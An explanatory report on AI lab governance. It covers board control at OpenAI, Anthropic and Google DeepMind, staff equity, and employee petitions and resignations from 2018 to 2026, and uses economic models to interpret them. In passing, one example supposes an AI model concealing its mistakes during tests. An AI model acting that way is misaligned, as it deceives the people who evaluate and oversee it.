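# What employee petitions and mass resignations reveal about AI lab governance

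## AI companies, their boards and the ways staff can object

Employees of AI companies have publicly protested against their employers since 2018, when thousands of Google staff signed a letter against a Pentagon contract. Some groups later threatened to leave together. Individuals resigned and published warnings, and others took their case to governors, state prosecutors or courts. Most of these disputes concern *frontier labs*, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

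AI lab governance means the rules and bodies that determine what an AI company builds, releases and sells, and who can stop it. Outsiders see little of this process, and staff letters and resignations are among the few public signs of it from people who have watched the decisions up close. But employees may sign a letter because of their conscience, their friends, their boss or their shares in the company. Knowing who runs the companies and what the signer stood to lose makes a signature easier to interpret.

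### Who can overrule management

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed this arrangement so that a body with a public mission has power over the board, while Google DeepMind has no such body.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board governed that subsidiary until October 2025. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the business, and the board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Neither investors nor staff could vote on the board's members. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

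On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation*. That is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employees, adds that a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%. If votes follow shares, employees and other investors would need Microsoft or the Foundation to join them to reach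 two thirds.

The coalition called the new arrangement a significant downgrade from the old nonprofit's control over management, but much better than OpenAI's first proposal. The directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, insisted on these terms before agreeing not to object.

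The weak point is that largely the same people sit on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two as "virtually identical" except for the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. So an OpenAI employee who takes an objection past management to the Foundation mostly reaches directors who already oversee the business, including Altman, the chief executive. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined later, in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Christiano wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce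 the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose up to five trustees have no financial interest in the company, fills four of the seven board seats, and shareholders fill the other three in a general vote, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus for the company's stock market listing. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Unless most of them agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, and the share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark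 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The trustees appoint their own successors. Their power lies mainly in choosing directors, since they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, and the required supermajority grew over time, as its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). In June, when Anthropic had just filed confidentially for its listing, Fortune (2026) covered a paper comparing OpenAI and Anthropic and called the investors' power to end the trust a "kill switch". After a close reading of the later filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together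 can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, provides for Class E shares that go to staff other than the co-founders, have no economic value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. It is unusual for staff to get a vote through their jobs rather than by investing money, and this arrangement dates only from November 2026.

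Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, and Google DeepMind is now a unit of Google's parent, Alphabet, without an independent board. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes that elect it. DeepMind researchers who object to a contract therefore have to persuade a much larger company that earns most of its money from advertising and has many employees doing unrelated work.

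### Shares, vesting and the price of leaving

The labs pay a good part of their staff's compensation in shares or promises of shares. These grants *vest*, meaning that the employee comes to own them in instalments, commonly over four years and often after an initial one-year wait called the cliff. Someone who leaves early normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest, though an exit agreement can add conditions, such as a non-disparagement clause that forbids criticism of the company.

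Suppose an engineer receives 4,800 shares worth $50 each, or $240,000, which vest over four years with none vesting in the first year. An engineer who leaves after eleven months keeps no shares. At twelve months 1,200 shares vest, and after that 100 vest each month. An engineer who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,800 shares, worth $90,000, and gives up 3,000, worth $150,000. If the share price has doubled by then, the forfeited shares are worth $300,000. A company's rapid growth thus makes it more expensive to resign, even though the contract is the same.

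Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no public market. The company may organise a *tender offer*, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors at a set price, but staff who need money for a house, or for a tax bill on the shares themselves, may wait a long time for one. A stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) lets staff sell on any trading day, usually after a lock-up of some months in which insiders may not sell.

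Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading on the Nasdaq. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in equity (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but the average doesn't show how much holdings differ between someone who joined in 2021 and someone who joined last spring.

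OpenAI remains private. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that it would list in 2027 or sooner, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, but lowered the target when investors showed less interest than it had hoped for. That round has not closed, and the one that closed in March valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

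OpenAI's restructuring also changed what its staff own. Under the old structure, employees and investors held a share of future profits, but any profit above 100 times a holding's original value would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer. Employees and investors now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which is publicly traded, so they can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. A crisis at DeepMind would probably also hurt them less financially, because Alphabet has many other sources of income.

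### Forms of action

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation. People can complain from within, which he called *voice*, or they can leave, which he called *exit*.

The mildest way for staff to object is an internal complaint, such as an email to a manager, an awkward question at a staff meeting or a call to the company's hotline. Outsiders rarely hear of these complaints and cannot count them. In a petition or open letter, several people sign a demand or warning, either by name or anonymously. It may go to the chief executive, the board or a government. Some petitions circulate inside a company for months before a journalist obtains a copy.

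A threat to resign combines voice with the prospect of exit. The signers say they will leave unless the company meets a condition, and if it does so in time, they keep their jobs. Someone who resigns with a public statement, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026, has already given up the job. Many others leave without giving reasons, which makes their departures much harder to interpret.

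Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it, such as a director, a regulator or a legislator. Unlike a petitioner, who states a position, a whistleblower provides information the recipient did not have, for example a document or an account of a skipped test.

With the court's permission, current or former staff can also file a brief offering facts or arguments in a lawsuit between other parties. This option is attractive because courts can bind both companies and governments. In a dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and military contractors. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*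 (2026).

Lastly, staff can seek union recognition, which means that the employer agrees to negotiate with a trade union that represents them. The company then has to keep talking to the union, at least about pay and working conditions, whereas it can ignore a letter once the press stops covering it. OpenAI has no recognised union.

### Four motives

A *safety judgment* is a belief, based on what a person knows of the technology or the company, that a course of action is dangerous or safe. For example, a researcher who has watched a model conceal its mistakes during tests may want the company to delay the release. An engineer has a *moral objection* if they refuse to work on a targeting system for drones because they believe its intended use is wrong, and would refuse even if it never hit the wrong person.

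*Loyalty* is attachment to a leader, to colleagues or to a mission. A *financial stake* is something to gain or lose in pay or shares from the outcome of a dispute. Either can lead an employee to sign a letter supporting a dismissed boss. A designer might sign out of loyalty because the boss hired her and she trusts him, even if she doesn't know why the board acted. Her colleague might sign because he expects the company to collapse and his shares to lose their value.

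Their two signatures look alike on paper. One person can also have several of these motives at once, and a judgment about safety can favor the employer. Someone who believes their lab is the most careful in the industry has a safety reason to stay and defend its leaders.

### Main episodes, 2018 to 2026

Where signatures kept arriving after publication, the table gives an early count.

| Date | Company | Demand or warning | Number | Immediate outcome |
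|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage | More than 3,000 staff | Google said in June that it would not renew the contract |
| February 2019 | Microsoft | Cancel a US Army contract for HoloLens headsets | More than 50 staff | Microsoft kept the contract |
| December 2020 | Google | Explain the ousting of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru | More than 2,600 staff | Google promised a review; Gebru did not return |
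| October 2021 | Google and Amazon | Leave Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government | About 400 staff, anonymously | Both companies kept the contract |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | 738 of 770 staff | Altman returned within days, under a reshaped board |
| April 2024 | Google | Leave Project Nimbus (office sit-ins) | Dozens of staff | Google dismissed 28 people within days, and more later |
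| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | End contracts with military organisations | About 200 staff | Google kept the contracts |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Warning that safety had lost priority (resignation of Jan Leike) | 1 | OpenAI dissolved the team that Leike had co-led |
| June 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Protect staff who warn the public about AI risks | 13 current and former staff | OpenAI pointed to its existing reporting channels |
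| September 2024 | Several frontier labs | Sign California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 (letter to the governor) | More than 100 current and former staff | The governor vetoed the bill |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Keep the nonprofit in control (court brief) | 12 former staff | OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would keep control |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stop the restructuring (letter to two attorneys general) | More than 30 people, former staff among them | OpenAI revised the plan in May; it took effect in October |
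| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Union representation, partly over military work | About 300 staff in London | No immediate recognition |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Support Anthropic's limits on military use of AI | More than 300 staff | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Warning about irresponsible AI development (resignation of Jacob Coxon) | 1 | Wide public attention |

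## What a signature or a resignation can tell an outsider

An outsider who learns that 300 people signed a letter, or that a researcher resigned, has to infer what those people know about the company. The usual starting point is Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which explains why the same discontent leads one person to complain, another to leave and a third to do neither.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

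Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's state railway, which carried peanuts slowly and badly despite strong competition from lorries. He concluded that the competition had done harm. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its loudest critics, and because the government covered its losses, managers hardly felt the missing revenue.

If the researchers who worry most about safety are the first to leave a frontier lab, the people most likely to organise the next petition will be gone, and the next staff survey will show a happier workforce even though the company has changed nothing.

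In the markets Hirschman described, leaving is usually easier than complaining. A buyer can switch detergents at once, whereas complaining to the manufacturer takes time and effort. Employees of an AI company often find it easier to complain. Signing a petition takes a minute, though it may annoy a manager, while resigning can mean giving up unvested shares. Signatures are therefore likely to far outnumber resignations, even where employees feel strongly.

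A complaint is also easier to interpret than a departure. Lowenstein (2025), a financial journalist, gives the example of a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. She may ignore the complaint, but she knows what is wrong. If the diner never comes back, the restaurant can't tell whether the hamburger was the reason. Lowenstein adds that people can complain repeatedly, but lose that option when they leave. This is less true of an AI researcher, who can resign and then publish an essay. But a former employee no longer sees the test results and internal discussions that made their opinion valuable, so their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

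An engineer who is loyal to the lab stays longer than an indifferent colleague would, and spends that time arguing for change if there seems to be any hope of it. When such a person finally leaves, it probably means more than the departure of someone who joined six months ago. Because of the delay, outsiders also hear of the trouble late.

Hirschman saw another reason to stay. A customer can escape a bad detergent by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. He had in mind American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts, partly because they thought policy would get even worse without them. Similarly, leaving a lab does not protect a researcher who believes it may build something dangerous. One researcher may therefore resign in protest while another with the same fear stays to influence the work.

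Managers take complaints more seriously when they think the complainers might leave. Hirschman noticed that people who cannot leave have no credible threat, but people who can leave too easily don't bother to complain first. Management will believe an engineer who threatens to leave for a competitor that has made an offer, whereas one whose work visa depends on the job will struggle to convince anyone. But the engineer with the offer also has less to lose by leaving, so although the company has more reason to give in, outsiders have less reason to think that the engineer is sacrificing anything for a belief.

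### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can pick out good applicants when everybody claims to be good. His *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that education can help even if it teaches nothing useful. In his example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a weaker applicant *y*, in money and effort, and a stronger one half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else.

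Suppose the required level is 1.5. A weaker applicant who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A stronger applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so studies. The employer can then tell them apart by their diplomas. Any required level between 1 and 2 works. Below 1 everyone studies and above 2 nobody does, so either way the employer learns nothing.

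A large sacrifice therefore informs outsiders only if it is easier for people who have the quality in question than for people who lack it. Spence counted time and psychological strain among the costs of a signal. Engineers who resign forfeit the same shares whatever they believe, but they differ in how hard it is to stay. Someone who thinks the lab is doing something reckless may find each working day unpleasant, while a contented colleague would be giving up the money for no reason. This makes a resignation a *costly signal*, an act that informs others because someone without the belief would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice.

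How much a resignation costs also depends on the person's circumstances and expectations. An engineer who expects the company to collapse gives up shares they consider nearly worthless, so their departure may reflect their view of the company's finances rather than its safety. Someone who has already sold $10 million of stock may hardly miss the rest. Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares freely, a resignation there will probably be weaker evidence of conviction than it was when most of their wealth was in shares they couldn't readily sell.

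Employers in Spence's model hire many people and later find out how well each one works, so they can correct their beliefs about what a diploma means. The public lacks this advantage when judging a warning that AI will cause a catastrophe, because the warning may stay unresolved for many years. Few people resign publicly more than once, so outsiders usually can't check their earlier warnings either.

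### Hidden opinions

The personal risk of speaking out also keeps sincere people quiet. The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes a person's *private preference*, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their *public preference*, the position they express. He uses the term preference falsification for choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presents a model in which people weigh the rewards and punishments they get from others against the discomfort of betraying their own view. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, since one voice among many hardly changes it. The rewards for joining a side grow with its size, so people who dislike a government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. When a minor event makes the opposition look a little stronger, a few speak up, which encourages others to do the same.

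Kuran's main case is the Iranian revolution. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, and 16 months later he was in exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would suppress the unrest.

Before a petition circulates at an AI company, staff may hide their doubts from the manager who decides their promotions. Once most of a team has signed, someone who disagrees with the petition may sign it too, to avoid standing out. Outsiders could therefore underestimate the staff's discontent one week and overestimate it the next.

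There is some evidence that educated people often hide their views. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had pretended to be more progressive than they were to succeed socially or academically. But the students were asked whether they had ever done this, so a single occasion would count as a yes. The result doesn't measure how far public and private opinion differ at any given moment, and AI engineers with large salaries may behave differently from students who want good grades.

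Anonymous petitions are closer to Kuran's secret ballot because they remove much of the risk of signing. But taking that risk would have shown conviction, so a long anonymous list may include many people who don't care very much. Outsiders also have to trust whoever checked that the signers really work at the company. With a named petition, many more employees may agree than are willing to sign.

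### Thresholds and cascades

People also look at how many others have signed. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

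If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same troublemaker breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by only one person.

Let *F(x)* be the share of the group whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and *r(t)* the share who have joined by step *t*. Then *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*, and people stop joining when *F(r) = r*. The outcome can depend heavily on how widely thresholds vary. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25. Under this rule, about 6 people eventually join if the standard deviation is 12.2, but nearly all 100 join if it is 12.3.

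Granovetter meant the model to cover strikes too, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Petitions work similarly, because being one of five signers is much riskier than being one of five hundred. So a letter with 40 names and a letter with 700 may come from workforces with almost the same opinions, and a petition that attracts few signers is poor evidence that staff are content.

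Real groups are probably less fragile than this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. In the second crowd, one person who joined on a whim would close the gap and lead everyone else to join. Turnout is therefore easier to predict, but a large turnout still doesn't prove strong feeling. Macy and Evtushenko also studied conditions in which collective action succeeds even though the group has little interest in it.

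In Granovetter's riot, each new participant makes it safer to join. People may also join because they suspect the others know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analysed this second possibility. In a *cascade*, people join because others have joined, so later signatures add little information.

In their model, applied to a petition, employees decide one after another whether to sign. Each has a private hint about whether the complaint is sound, and the hint is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier colleagues decided, but not the hints those colleagues had.

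1. The first employee follows her hint and, say, signs.
2. The second signs if his hint agrees. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have signed, the third employee should sign even when her own hint is negative, because the two earlier decisions outweigh it.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have signed in any case and learns nothing from her signature. He is in the same position as she was, so he signs too, as does everyone after him.

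If each employee's hint is right 70% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives about a 25% chance that a long line of employees ends up copying the wrong answer. If 100 employees instead voted on their own hints without seeing the others' votes, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times, because the votes would reveal information that mostly stays private when employees copy each other.

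Cascades like this can also reverse quickly. Because everyone relies on a few early decisions, a modest piece of public news, such as a board's account of its reasons, may change what people do. Mistakes are also easier to correct if employees can see one another's partial evidence as well as their decisions, because contrary evidence then accumulates. So a petition in which twenty people describe what they saw can be more informative than a list of several hundred names.

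In the model, people act in a fixed order and don't talk to each other. Staff at a real company talk before they sign, which may spread good information or merely one persuasive organiser's opinion. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of this research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, concludes that people who learn by watching others sometimes pool their information efficiently and sometimes stop learning altogether.

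### How far the evidence should move an outsider

Bayes' rule shows how much a signature or resignation should change the odds that a complaint is sound. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability that an employee would act this way if the complaint were sound, divided by the probability that they would do so if it were not. The probabilities in the examples below are invented.

Suppose almost all employees are inclined to sign a letter, as at OpenAI in November 2023. If 97% would sign when the complaint is sound and 90% would sign when it is not, a signature is about 1.08 times as likely when the complaint is sound. An outsider who thought the complaint had a 50% chance of being sound should raise that estimate to only about 52%. Now suppose 2% of employees would give up shares to leave when the complaint is sound and 0.2% would when it is not. A resignation is then 10 times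 as likely when the complaint is sound, and should raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to about 91%.

Two reasonable people can also learn of the same resignation and still disagree about the complaint, because they began with different estimates of whether it was sound. Someone who initially gave it a 5% chance would raise that to about 34% after the resignation.

By the same numbers, an employee's refusal to sign the popular letter is fairly informative, since 3% would decline if the complaint were sound and 10% if it were not. An outsider who started at 50% that the complaint is sound would drop to 23%. An employee who doesn't resign tells an outsider almost nothing, because 98% would stay if the complaint were sound and 99.8% if it were not. The outsider's estimate would fall only from 50% to 49.5%. Nearly everyone stays whether or not they agree with the critics, so staying can't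 be taken as consent.

The 91% in the resignation example applies to an employee whom the outsider picked in advance, but the public usually hears about whichever employee happened to leave. At a company with 5,000 staff, the example's rates would produce about 100 such departures if the complaint were sound and about 10 if it were not, so only one departure would be evidence against the complaint. Nobody knows the true rates, but a large company will have a few unhappy leavers in any year, so the share of staff who leave is more useful than the fact that someone did.

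Multiplying the ratio once for every signature is also a mistake, because the signers have heard the same rumours, trust the same colleagues and often own the same shares, so their judgments tend to be wrong together. If the signatures were independent, ten on the popular letter would move even odds to about 68%, and 700 would produce near certainty.

If *n* judgments have equal variance and each pair has correlation *r*, their average is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judgments, because correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With *r* = 0.1, 700 signatures are equivalent to 700/70.9, or about 10, independent judgments.

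| Signatures | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.01 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 700 | 700 | 88 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many people sign, their signatures cannot be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones. At *r* = 0.1, 7,000 signatures would be worth about 10. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the errors of every pair of signers are equally correlated, but two people on one team probably share more of their errors than two people in different countries. Signatures from many teams and levels of seniority should therefore count for more than the same number from one team.

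### Sincere people who are wrong

Someone who resigns with a public warning, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, may be sincere and still misjudge the danger. What a person gives up for a belief is evidence of how strongly they hold it, but people have sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular date. To judge whether a warning is accurate, an outsider has to ask what the person could observe and whether documents or other witnesses support the account. Studies of whistleblowers in other industries give some idea of how often insiders who take such risks turn out to be right.

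People can also resign for reasons unrelated to the complaint. Suppose that quarrels with managers and generous offers from competitors lead another 1% of staff to leave whether or not the complaint is sound. The resignation rates in the earlier example become 3% if it is sound and 1.2% if it isn't, so a resignation raises a 50% chance that the complaint is sound to only 71%. Details about the person can make a resignation more informative. A researcher who had raised the same concern internally for a year, and who left without another job, is less likely to have left for money.

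Anger is harder to interpret. A manager may have sidelined a researcher because she objected to a release. She would then leave with both a personal grievance and a safety judgment, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the judgment because of the grievance.

A bias that all insiders share is worse than correlated errors, because it can shift everyone's judgment in the same direction. Frontier labs tend to attract people who already believe that very powerful AI is possible and near. If that belief is mistaken, a company's critics and defenders may both overestimate what is at stake. Insiders may also worry too little about the risks, because they have grown used to them and their wealth depends on the company's success. A letter signed by employees of several companies helps somewhat, because the signers have different bosses and own different shares. But people move between these companies,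 so the signers are less independent than their employers' names suggest.

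## Petitions against military and government contracts, 2018 to 2025

The protests against government contracts go back far enough to show which concessions lasted. Google's staff won the best-known protest in 2018, but less than seven years later the company withdrew the main written promise it had made in response.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Google agreed in September 2017 to supply Project Maven with software to label objects in drone footage. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018, shortly before the press did.

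More than 3,000 people had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by early April, and more than 4,000 had signed by June. The letter opened with their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war" (IT-Online, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, according to Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*.

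About a dozen Google employees resigned. Many explained why in an internal document, which several people described to Gizmodo (2018). Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work. Others complained that executives no longer listened, or also objected to unrelated matters such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One had realised they couldn't in good faith recommend Google to anyone, and wondered why they still worked there.

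Google replied that the software only flagged images for human review and would save lives and spare analysts tedious work. It also said it was merely supplying open-source software that the Pentagon could have used without its help. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the project. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, held several debates with speakers for and against Maven. So some staff supported the contract, but the petition recorded only those who opposed it.

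Greene had told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) revealed that in September 2017 her sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. The team also linked Maven to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media", so executives were worried about publicity months before any employee protested.

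On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek a follow-on, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Days later Google published its AI Principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same document, it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

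Google did less than the signers had asked. It completed the Maven contract instead of cancelling it, and it pledged not to build weapons but did not rule out other military work. The pledge covered technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Since Google had called Maven "non-offensive", a later manager could have argued that the pledge allowed a similar project.

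In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the Pentagon programme and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, eventually took over the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google had dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

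### Dragonfly and the ethics council

Two months after the Maven decision, The Intercept revealed that Google was building Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results about subjects such as democracy and peaceful protest. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter. According to KQED, they complained that they lacked the information "to make ethically informed decisions about our work" and that most of them had learned of the project from the media. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned and took his concerns to the Senate.

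In November 2018, Google employees published a letter under their own names opposing the company's censored search product for China. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* reproduced it in full. Ten people signed at first, and more than 600 had signed by the end of the week. They argued that the product would make Google complicit in human rights abuses and make it harder for the company to refuse other governments the same concessions.

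Gizmodo's *More Than 600 Google Employees Are Demanding an End to Project Dragonfly* reported that roughly 500 employees had signed a letter in favour of Dragonfly. They argued that Google's mission was to make information available to everyone and that China had more internet users than any other country, according to 9to5Google's *Some Googlers support Dragonfly in opposing letter calling to continue project*. Executives had briefed only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff, so most signers on both sides probably knew little beyond what they had read in the press. The two letters are good evidence of a moral disagreement inside Google but provide little evidence of what the software would have done.

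Google's privacy staff, a smaller group with more direct authority, may have mattered more. Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches that people in China typed into 265.com, a web directory Google owned. The privacy staff should have reviewed this but learned of it only from The Intercept. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data. Two people familiar with the plans said this effectively ended the work, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), though sources also credited the leaks and the backlash. In July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. Google told BuzzFeed News that this was nothing new (*A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated" …*).

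Staff also shaped who advised Google on ethics. In March 2019 the company announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss difficult cases under its AI Principles (Walker, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, 2019). One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Some employees objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. Within days 2,476 employees had signed a petition for her removal (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, 2019), and more than 300 outside experts and advocates joined them (Common Dreams, 2019).

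Google closed the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2019), a council member, had valued colleagues who would tell Google exactly what they thought but change their minds when they learned something new. The petition succeeded, but Google ended up with less outside scrutiny than it had planned. How much less is debatable, because the council could only advise.

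### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft employees campaigned in the same job market and achieved much less. In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant families at the border, more than 100 employees asked the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the contract covered email, calendars and document management and had nothing to do with separating families, and Microsoft kept it.

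In October 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued for military work. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that he wrote that the people who defend the country "need and deserve our support", and that a company that withdrew would have less say in how the military used new technology. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), he also told employees that the company would help them move to other teams if they did not want to work on certain projects.

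Employees who object to a new use of work they have already finished gain little by moving to another team. HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings, already existed when Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt it for soldiers. In February 2019, some Microsoft employees protested that the company was helping the US government to "increase lethality" with tools they had built, according to GeekWire. They wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and appoint an outside ethics board with power to enforce this policy, as Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019) reported. The number of signers grew from about 50 to more than 250, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*.

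Nadella refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019), he said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies to protect people's freedoms, and that the decision was not about what 100 people wanted. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets for up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The programme then ran into trouble for a different reason, as soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea. Microsoft handed the lead role to Anduril, a defence company, in 2025.

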